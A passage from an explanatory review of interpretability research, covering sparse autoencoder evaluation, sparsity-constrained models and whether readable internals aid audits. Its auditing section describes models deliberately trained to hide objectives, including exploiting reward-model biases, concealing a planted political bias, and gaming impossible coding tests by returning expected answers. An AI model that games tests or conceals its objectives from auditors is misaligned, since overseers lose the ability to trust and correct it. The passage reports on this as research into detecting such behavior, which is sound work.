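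The likely reason is that even a random network usually gives a token a similar vector each time it appears. An SAE can learn a feature for that token, and an explanation such as "activates on the word *river*" is easy to test. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with new random numbers every time the token appeared, and scores fell to near 0.5.

A different measure did separate trained from random models. For each feature, the researchers calculated how its total activation was spread over different tokens:

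H = −Σ qₜ log₂ qₜ

Here qₜ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t. H is 0 if the feature activates on only one token and 2 if it activates equally on four. In trained models, H rose in later layers, which suggests those features were more abstract. In random models, H tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

A high fuzzing score can therefore come from features that reveal almost nothing about what the model has learned. A low score is also ambiguous, because abstract features may be harder to explain than token detectors even if they are more useful. Tests with a known right answer may work better. For example, Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess games, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

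### Problems with automatic scoring

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found another problem in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. In 500 features from a small GPT-2 model, text that activated a feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and text that did not had 3.6. A simple rule that counted the marks, and knew how many the non-activating texts had, was right 96.9% of the time. Language models that read the explanations were right only 83.8% of the time. (Both figures give equal weight to activating and non-activating texts.)

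The language models may not have used this clue, since removing it did not change the average score of the one model the paper retested. The explanations were also informative. On ordinary passages, predictions based on the right explanation had an average correlation of 0.331 with a feature's activations, compared with 0.013 for predictions based on a shuffled explanation. The paper concludes that the absolute scores mean little, but it does not find that published rankings are wrong. It did not test whether the clues affect comparisons between model sizes.

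Average scores can also hide problems with the features that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured each feature's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input, across hundreds of SAEs. The most dominant features tended to be less interpretable and more likely to duplicate one another.

Suppose an SAE has 99 clear features and one that mixes unrelated concepts, and the mixed feature accounts for 30% of the activation on a typical input. The SAE would be 99% clear by a simple average, but 30% of what an examiner sees on a typical input would be hard to interpret. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang studied, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation, and for more than 30% in some SAEs.

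Making an SAE sparser may not solve this. For one GPT-2 model, dominance rose with sparsity in 17 of 18 combinations of SAE design and size. An examiner would have fewer features to read on each input, but would depend more on the ones that tend to be hardest to interpret. Comparisons between language models should therefore also report scores weighted by dominance.

### How features change during training

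Comparing versions of one model from different points in training avoids some of the problems of comparing models of different sizes, because the number of units stays constant. Researchers can do this with a crosscoder, an SAE trained on the activations of several versions at once. Each feature in its dictionary has a separate direction for each version, so researchers can see when the feature appears and how it changes.

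In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders on Pythia and found that most features began to form around a specific point in training, while more complex patterns emerged later. They also found causal links between these changes and the model's performance on other tasks.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a similar change. Some features from early in training detect a particular piece of a word, such as "-ans" in "vans". Later features respond to more abstract groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. The shift toward abstract features continued after accuracy stopped improving, so two versions of a model could score equally well on a test but differ in how abstract their features are.

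More abstract features are not necessarily harder to understand. For example, "nouns formed from verbs" is a short and precise description, although an examiner needs some grammar to recognize the pattern. Features become more complex during training, as in Fel and colleagues' work on vision, but neither crosscoder study shows that people understand the later ones less well. Researchers could test how well people understand features from early and late versions of the same model, using dictionaries of equal size.

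### Other training objectives

Almost all of this evidence comes from models trained to predict the next token. None of these studies trains the same network on the same text with different objectives and compares readability at equal performance. So they cannot show whether next-token prediction makes a model harder to read than another objective would.

The toy networks still suggest that superposition should have similar benefits for next-token models and for models trained with masked prediction, the method behind BERT. A masked-prediction model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. It chooses from the same kind of vocabulary as a next-token model, and rare facts are just as useful to it.

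Contrastive training for text embeddings, in which a model might learn to match questions with their answers, could have a different effect. The loss rewards only information that helps tell the right answer from the others, so the final embedding may lose details such as spelling and contain fewer features. But one embedding has to summarize a whole passage, so more of its features may be active at once. Liu and colleagues found that the toy network's loss rose roughly in proportion to the average number of active features. If more features were active, superposition would cause more interference, and an SAE would have to separate more features on each input.

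A fair test would compare the three objectives using the same architecture, text and SAE size, with models that transfer equally well. It would also need a copy of the network with random weights as a baseline.

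## What built-in sparsity costs in performance

Developers can train a model to have readable structure, rather than look for it afterward, and measure the effect on performance. Most attempts force many of the model's numbers to be zero. In image embeddings, this has lowered accuracy by a few points at most until about 95% of the values are zero. In language models, the strictest version sets nearly all the weights to zero and needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the same performance. The penalty has been much smaller in some language models, but their constraints cover less of the network.

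### Ruling out rotations

Rotating all the embeddings together leaves a standard contrastive loss unchanged. In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed this freedom to rotate with one change to SimCLR, applying ReLU to the network's output so that no value could be negative.

Suppose pictures of cats have the embedding (1, 0) and pictures of cars have (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The similarity between them is still zero, so an ordinary contrastive loss is the same for both arrangements, although each unit now responds to both cats and cars. The non-negative version rules out the second arrangement because it contains −0.71. The only other arrangement it allows with the same similarities swaps the two units, so each unit still responds to only one category.

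The constraint also produces zeros, because the loss pushes unrelated images towards low similarity, and two non-negative vectors have a dot product of zero only if no unit is active in both. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 90% of the values for a typical image were zero, while ordinary SimCLR embeddings had almost no zeros.

The idea comes from non-negative matrix factorization, an older technique that approximates a table of non-negative numbers by multiplying smaller non-negative tables. When researchers applied it to photographs of faces, it found recognizable parts of the face. For one version of the contrastive loss, the connection is exact. Let A be a table with a row and a column for every possible crop of every photograph. Each entry is the probability that training pairs the two crops, adjusted for how common each crop is. Training then minimizes

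‖A − FFᵀ‖²

where each row of F is the embedding of one crop, multiplied by the square root of that crop's probability. Ordinary contrastive learning allows any numbers in F, and the new method allows only non-negative ones.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best non-negative embedding is unique, apart from the order and scale of its units, if each hidden category of images has at least one image that belongs to no other category. Each unit then represents the probability that an image belongs to a particular category. The proof also assumes that the two images in a training pair are drawn independently from the same category. Two crops of one photograph fit this assumption only if the categories are very narrow.

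Making SimCLR non-negative did not reduce its accuracy. On ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a linear probe reached 69.4% with the non-negative version and 68.7% with the ordinary one. With fine-tuning, the non-negative version reached 79.2% and the ordinary one 77.3%. These tests used the encoder's output, but the zeros appear only in the output of the projector, the module after the encoder. On the projector's output, the probe reached 68.9% with the non-negative version and 66.8% with the ordinary one. The non-negative version's accuracy stayed at 68.9% when the probe could use only the 512 most active of the 2,048 units, but fell to 64.3% with 512 random units. An examiner could therefore ignore the less active three-quarters of the units without lowering the probe's accuracy.

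The non-negative method seems to produce a limited number of distinctive units and many that are no more distinctive than before. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each unit reveals about an image that the other units do not. For the top ten units, the average score was 5.93 with the method and 0.79 without it. Across all units, the averages were almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.47.

### Choosing the share of zeros

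Developers can also decide in advance how sparse an embedding should be. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified LpJEPA*, changed LeJEPA's target distribution, which looks the same after any rotation. To draw a value from their new target, they take a random number x with a probability density proportional to

exp(−|x − μ|ᵖ / (pσᵖ))

and replace it with zero if it is negative. Setting p to 2 gives a Gaussian before this replacement, and setting p to 1 gives a Laplace distribution. The share of zeros is the probability that x falls below zero. With p = 2 and σ = 1, it is 50% when μ is 0, 84% when μ is −1 and 98% when μ is −2.

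The network's output passes through ReLU. The loss then takes a batch of embeddings and an equal number of samples from the target, projects both sets onto a random direction, sorts the two lists of values and averages the squared differences between them. LeJEPA can use a fixed bell curve instead of samples because its Gaussian target has the same shape in every direction. The new target's shape depends on the direction, so this loss uses samples, and rotating the embeddings would usually raise it.

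On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy declined slowly as the share of zeros grew and dropped sharply only beyond about 95%. The table shows results on ImageNet-100, including a new test of the non-negative contrastive method:

| Method | Nonzero values | Accuracy from encoder | Accuracy from projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 100% | 84.8% | 79.5% |
| Rectified LpJEPA (p = 2, μ = 0) | 73% | 85.1% | 80.0% |
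| Rectified LpJEPA (p = 2, μ = −2.5) | 2.2% | 82.0% | 67.8% |
| Rectified LpJEPA (p = 1, μ = −3) | 1.0% | 82.7% | 71.9% |
| SimCLR | 100% | 83.4% | 77.9% |
| Non-negative contrastive learning | 0.9% | 82.6% | 76.9% |

The setting with 73% nonzero values did not reduce accuracy, but it would not save an examiner much work. It was also less sparse than intended, since the formula predicts 50% for μ = 0. In other tests, Kuang and colleagues found that the predicted and actual shares matched closely. The ImageNet-100 results include no version of Rectified LpJEPA with between 3% and 69% nonzero values. On CIFAR-100, a version with 5% nonzero values was 0.9 points less accurate than LeJEPA with a probe on the encoder's output and 3.6 points less accurate with a probe on the projector's.

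The projector's accuracy matters more for auditing because the zeros are in its output. Developers usually discard the projector and use the encoder's output, which the training loss does not directly make sparse. A developer who used the sparse vector instead would get at most 80.0% accuracy from the versions in the table, compared with 84.8% from an ordinary LeJEPA encoder. Most of this drop comes from using the projector's output instead of the encoder's, since LeJEPA's own projector has nearly the same accuracy as the best sparse one.

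In this comparison, the non-negative contrastive method scored about a point lower than SimCLR, whereas Wang and colleagues had found a small gain. Differences this small probably depend on the training recipe, and the benchmarks are also small. In a short training run on the full ImageNet, Rectified LpJEPA reached 58.0%, compared with 60.5% for VICReg, an older method whose embeddings aren't sparse. Rectified LpJEPA reached 60.6% when its loss also compared the distributions along the main directions in which the embeddings varied.

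Sparsity alone does not show that people can understand a unit. A unit that is active on only 1% of images might respond to both herons and buses. Kuang and colleagues show that their units are more independent of one another than VICReg's, but independence is also a statistical property. Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, finding that the images that activate a unit belong to the same class more often with their method than with SimCLR. Because this test uses existing labels, it provides little evidence about units that respond to something nobody has labelled.

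### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained the whole network rather than only its embedding. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell gradually during training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then take input from only a few others, which made it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

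To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could do the task:

1. Give every node a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the representation that all layers share.
2. When a switch is off, hold the node at its average activation over the training text.
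3. Train the switches to lower the error on the task while leaving as few nodes on as possible, and find the smallest set that reaches a loss of 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.
4. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with a similar training loss. When the researchers switched off only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

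The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

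These examples probably show the method at its best. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. In circuits for more complex tasks, a concept was often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

At a fixed total model size, making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same reduced both circuit size and loss. A developer can therefore recover some performance with a larger model, although the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text generally lowered the loss but made the circuits larger. Similarly, accuracy rose in the later part of Zimmermann and colleagues' training run while units became less readable.

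The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. One reason is that the fastest circuits in Nvidia's H100 chip, which multiply dense blocks of numbers, cannot skip zeros that are scattered irregularly. Those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip, so the chip either multiplies mostly zeros or uses the slower circuits. Training also needs dense calculations to decide which weights to keep. Gao and colleagues expect that models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones, which would rule them out as replacements for the most capable models.

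Sparse models might still help people study a dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small modules called bridges that translate the activations of each into those of the other. Training rewarded matching the dense model's predictions even when a computation started in one model and finished in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used models with only four layers. To save computation, Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged sparse model only for a narrow set of important behaviors, such as deception.

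### Explaining individual weights

A small circuit explains one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for explanations of single weights that hold across all of a model's usual text. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a rule to describe those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies and calculated

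recovery = 1 − (L(rule) − L(original)) / (L(removed) − L(original))

where L is the loss. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies brings the increase down to 0.002. The recovery is then 0.8. If the researchers restore the weight only where the rule does not apply and the increase is still 0.009, the recovery is 0.1. A weight passes if the first number is at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25. The rule also has to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that covered everything would always recover the full effect.

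On text not used to write the rules, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably. (The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31%, which does not match its results table.) The fairest comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on short stories. In the sparse model 9.6% of the weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, 0.4% passed.

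Sparse training therefore made far more weights explainable, but even in the best model about 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test. Many of these hardly affect the loss, so any rule for them is hard to test. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed.

### Limiting how many neurons are active

Performance suffers less if a model keeps all its weights but only a few neurons can be active at a time. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons in its MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. For every token, the MLP kept its eight largest activations and set the others to zero.

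GPT-4o-mini scored each neuron by describing the texts that activated it most, then using that description to pick out other texts that activated it. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing. The sparse model's neurons were easier to describe, but it needed 8,192 per layer to match the loss the dense model reached with 1,024. A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 66.7%, so width explains only a small part of the difference in scores.

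The researchers trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Here K is the number of active neurons, and M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, the length of the model's representation. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the MLP 2.3 times as wide brings it back down.

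This drop in performance is far smaller than Gao and colleagues', but the method also explains less. Korznikov and colleagues found that a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction, but they counted only MLP neurons, so these circuits do not explain what attention does. Neurons that merely detect a particular word can also get high automatic scores.

The model allows a rare check on SAEs because the features an SAE should find are known in advance. The researchers trained an SAE on one layer's output with the correct number of features and sparsity. For each neuron, they compared the vector it adds to the output with the most similar vector in the SAE's dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.465, where 1 is perfect recovery. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. If SAEs do equally badly on ordinary models, training the structure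 in could give an examiner information that would be hard to recover afterwards.

The inactive neurons are exactly zero, which may also matter. An earlier design, SoLU, multiplies each activation by its softmax weight, so activations of 4, 1 and 0 become 3.74, 0.05 and 0. With SoLU, more neurons each responded to a single concept. But Barez and colleagues explain that the weakened neurons still mixed many features, and that a later normalization step could amplify them again. So the model could keep using superposition in neurons that looked almost inactive.

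Barez and colleagues also describe language models fine-tuned so that their attention heads draw on only a few earlier tokens. Performance stayed close to that of the original models. An examiner can more easily see which tokens such a model combines, but its neurons can be as hard to interpret as before.

### A language model built around named concepts

Developers can also choose the concepts themselves by using a concept bottleneck, which makes a model base its predictions on a list of named concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that strict bottlenecks reduce performance, so some designs add a second channel for information that the list does not cover.

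The largest example is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. An automatic system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses a token, an extra module splits its representation into three parts:

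h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum of vectors for named concepts. The second, u, is a sum of vectors for concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. Each possible token's score is a dot product with h, so it splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. An examiner can then list the concepts that raised a particular token's score.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the concepts on performance. The difference in training computation may account for much of the gap, and Steerling-8B also learned by filling in masked tokens rather than by predicting the next one.

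To measure the module's effect on performance more directly, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, using amounts of computation that differed by a factor of up to about 1,000. They conclude that the harm to performance does not grow with scale. For next-token models, loss was proportional to computation to the power −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. If both trends held, a thousandfold increase in computation would lower the loss of models with the module by about 7% relative to the others. The researchers attribute the faster improvement to a handicap in the smallest models, where the module takes up most of the parameters. It makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and 4% of Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 they predicted from the small models.

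All four of their interpretability measures also improved with computation. This supports the view that performance and interpretability can rise together, but less strongly than it seems to. Training directly rewards two of the measures and indirectly rewards a third, so larger models would be expected to do better on them. The third is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts:

(|k·w| + |u·w|) / (|k·w| + |u·w| + |ε·w|)

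where w is the token's vector. Unnamed concepts count as much as named ones. If the named concepts contribute 1, the unnamed ones 8 and the remainder 1, the result is 90%, although an examiner could put a name to only a tenth of the score. The fourth measure is better evidence, because training does not target it. A language model judged whether the tokens that each named concept promotes most fit the concept's label, and the fit improved with scale.

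### Why the price varies so much

The performance loss seems to depend more on how much of the network is constrained than on whether the model handles images or text. The two image methods constrain a single vector at the end of the network, so every earlier layer can still store features in superposition. Steerling-8B's module also acts only at the end, and its performance loss looks closer to theirs than to that of weight-sparse transformers. The module shows which concepts affected a word but not how the earlier layers computed those concepts. Gao and colleagues had to constrain every layer to get circuits that show such steps.

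The tests also differ in how much information a model needs. Choosing among 100 classes takes less than seven bits. An embedding with 2,048 units, of which 5% are active, has about 2⁵⁸⁰ possible patterns of active units, so it can lose a lot of information before its score on a 100-class test drops. Next-token prediction is more sensitive to lost information, because storing many rare facts improves a model's predictions. Testing sparse image embeddings on segmentation, depth and many unfamiliar datasets might therefore reveal a larger loss of performance. A sparse embedding for matching questions with answers might lose as little performance as the image embeddings did.

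Part of the contrast comes from what researchers measure. The image studies report lost accuracy for similar training, while Gao and colleagues report the extra computation needed for similar ability. A small loss in performance can take a lot of computation to recover. In Korznikov and colleagues' formula, for example, the same change in sparsity raises loss by 3% unless the MLP is made 2.3 times as wide.

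## Whether readable internals lead to better audits and finer control

A higher interpretability score may not help an examiner much in finding or fixing flaws. In a benchmark of 56 language models with planted flaws, SAEs hardly improved an automated examiner's success rate, which depended much more on how the researchers had planted the flaw. SAEs with more readable features were only somewhat better for steering a model's behavior. Changing one property at a time is easier when each coordinate represents one property, but researchers have shown this only in simulated and rendered worlds.

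### A blind audit of a hidden objective

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know about the flaw to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a test of this kind that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model (the system that scores a model's answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then investigated the model using behavioral tests, interpretability tools and the training data.

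*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team that failed did not have the data. SAEs also contributed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. But four teams with several tools each are too few to show how much the SAEs added. An auditor who can search the training data may also find the text that caused the model's flaw, no matter how hard the model's internals are to read.

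### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat audits many times. They planted 14 behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. To plant each behavior, they trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to admit the behavior, using either examples of good answers alone or a method called KTO, which also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviors with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of training against admission gave 56 models.

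The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the audited model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. This tool had another language model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

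The five tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four types of model.

SAEs did help with some behaviors. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE, it saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. But two of the tools that used only the model's text succeeded in 15 of 16.

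In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE revealed features for the format of programming problems, but the agents asked only general questions about puzzles and code. An examiner can therefore see a readable, relevant feature and still miss the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may be better at guessing the flaw from such clues.

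Tools can also mislead. One tool pushed the model's representations in a direction associated with honesty, and the model then often admitted to faults it did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

### How training changes the difficulty of an audit

In AuditBench, how a model was trained affected audit success more than most tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest models had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, while the hardest had learned from demonstrations and had KTO training. But the types also differed in how readily they confessed, so their internals may not explain the gap.

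Szablewski and colleagues trained small language models to show three harmless behaviors: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each behavior, they trained versions with seven methods, and they controlled for the behavior's strength by adjusting the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often. They then used four tools to try to detect the behavior from the models' internals. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

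Adding the behavior at the end of training usually made it easier to detect than mixing it into the model's original preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The behavior was also harder to detect in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified it in 16.3% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly. The researchers suggest that direct training leaves an obvious trace because its data is written in an unnatural style.

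No training method was consistently the easiest or hardest to audit across behaviors and models. The tools worked best when they could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the behavior, but an auditor may not have that version. The researchers left SAEs out of their main results because they found that SAEs gave little valid signal.

The experiment shows that two models can behave alike and still differ greatly in how easy they are to audit, but it varied only the later stages of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviors learned earlier to be harder to detect, but neither they nor Sheshadri and colleagues measured how changing the pretraining objective affects audit success. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviors will also help with ones that arise naturally.

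### Information that a model contains but does not use

SAEs and probes may help auditors less than expected because a model can represent a property without using it. Suppose a bird classifier computes h = (s, b), where s is 1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, and b is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the classifier's score for "waterbird" is s, the background has no effect on its answer. A probe with weights (0, 1) still decodes the background perfectly, but an auditor who took this as evidence of bias would be wrong.

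If the score were instead 0.4s + 0.6b, the probe would be just as accurate, but the classifier would rely mostly on the background. A waterbird on land would score −0.2, so the classifier would label it a landbird.

To tell these cases apart, an examiner has to intervene, for example by replacing b for the waterbird on land with its value from a photograph of water. If the score is s, the replacement leaves it at 1. If the score is 0.4s + 0.6b, the replacement raises it from −0.2 to 1 and changes the answer.

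In a real network, the examiner first has to find the direction that represents the background, and may find the wrong one. If 95% of the training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, a probe trained on them could predict the background from the bird's shape alone and be right 95% of the time. Removing the direction it found would remove the shape and cause errors, which the examiner might wrongly take as evidence that the network relies on the background. Training the probe on photographs in which birds and backgrounds are unrelated avoids this problem. Even if removing a direction causes no errors, the network may still use the background, because it may store it in several places, including some the examiner has not changed.

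In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) compared tools using models where they knew which information each model used. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following hidden rules. Each input had ten fields, such as brand, color and horsepower, and each model's rule used one to four of them. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, and had to predict other decisions.

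When the models gave no explanation or a false one, the most useful tools were based on gradients, which measure how much a small change to each field would alter the decision. These tools raised the agent's accuracy by three to five percentage points. SAEs did not reliably help, and neither did the logit lens, which shows what words a model would produce if an intermediate representation were its last. The output of both seemed to reflect mainly which fields and values were present, rather than which ones determined the decision. When the models gave true explanations, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that used the internals.

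Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here, I is the information about a new decision, in natural-log units, that the tool adds to what the examiner already knows. If I is 0.02, the best possible accuracy rises by at most 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the tool cannot improve the examiner's predictions, however readable its output is.

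### Whether more capable models are easier to audit

Good transfer arguably also helps auditors. They can decode only what a representation contains, so a representation that supports many tasks gives them more to find. For example, an auditor who suspects that a medical classifier relies on a hospital's scanner can test this more easily if a probe can identify the scanner. But if the encoder has removed all information about the scanner, the final classifier cannot rely on it. Richer representations therefore give auditors both more evidence and more possible flaws to check.

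Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) provide some evidence for the argument in *How to train your model organism*. Planting a behavior in a language model can damage its other abilities, and the amount of damage depends on the training method. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens revealed the planted behavior better in those that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The researchers also retrained 80 of the Pando models with a different method, and the logit lens tended to become most useful in the models whose general abilities improved most.

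In their own experiment, the relationship depended on the behavior. They audited 163 models, each with one of three medical biases, using the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Among models that favored low doses for Asian patients, the lens revealed more about the bias in those with more accurate medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). In one example, it showed words such as "minimal" as well as the patient's race in the more accurate model, but only race in the less accurate one. Among models that diagnosed women with rheumatoid arthritis too readily, the lens revealed less in those with better chat quality (a correlation of −0.40).

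A capable model might also be easier to audit because it explains its reasoning better. Across the models, audits without internal tools succeeded more often when a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

These results are only weak evidence that better pretraining helps auditors, because the models in each group had the same starting point and differed in how much later training had damaged them. Even if damage makes a model harder for auditors to read, a stronger pretrained model may not be easier to read than a weaker one.

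### Changing one factor at a time

The evidence that readable coordinates improve control is more direct. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a robot that should slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If a coordinate mixes the positions of the two objects, changing it would move both. Their DSReg rotation is meant to solve this problem.

In the images of eight colored patches, the average correlation between a coordinate and its best-matching factor was 0.625 before DSReg. If the embedding were an exact rotation of the factors, raising a coordinate with this correlation by one unit would move its main factor by 0.625 units. It would also move the other seven by a combined √(1 − 0.625²), or 0.78 units, so the side effects would be larger than the intended change.

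Zheng and colleagues tested editing in three simulated environments, including one in which a robot arm slides a puck. They chose a starting image and a goal image that differed mainly in one factor, or in two factors in one version of the test. They changed only the coordinates that differed most between the two images' representations, then retrieved the image closest to the result. An edit succeeded if it reached the goal and left the other factors nearly unchanged. Edits succeeded more often with DSReg in all three environments. However, they had made the representations by rotating each environment's true state, so the test did not include the errors of a trained encoder.

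They also tested encoders trained on rendered images. In the control test, a simple model learned from 64 recorded steps how actions change the embedding. It could use only two inputs to predict each coordinate. A planner then used the model to choose among recorded sequences of actions. The table shows this test and three others with similar restrictions:

| Test | Before DSReg | After DSReg |
|---|---|---|
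| Error using only a few coordinates, colored patches | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Error using only a few coordinates, moving objects | 2.29 | 1.41 |
| Control error | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Variation explained when predicting five steps ahead | 74% | 81% |

As with probes, DSReg matters less when a model can use every coordinate. Zheng and colleagues have not tested the method on a physical robot.

### Steering with readable features

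An examiner can also steer a model by adding an SAE feature's direction to its representation. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether this works better with more readable features. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored interpretability by how well a language model's description of a feature predicted which texts would activate it. (As with other automated scores, a high value can come from features that merely detect a word.)

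They then used the features to steer the models' answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the intended concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score was

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a feature gets no credit when its concept appears in nonsensical text.

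The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among the least sparse.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected features by how much strengthening each one changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero. A feature's effect on the output was therefore a better guide to steering than how easy the feature was to describe. This fits the distinction between information a model contains and information it uses. The study covered only language models, so the result may not apply to image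 encoders such as CLIP, where steering changes an embedding instead of a written answer.

### Longer pretraining can make models harder to adjust

Developers can also change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it, but this may damage its other abilities. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make the damage worse. They compared versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse at following them and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on half as many tokens.

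The researchers found no such decline in the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. A decline might appear with longer training, but the result for the smaller model does not show that all large models become harder to adjust.

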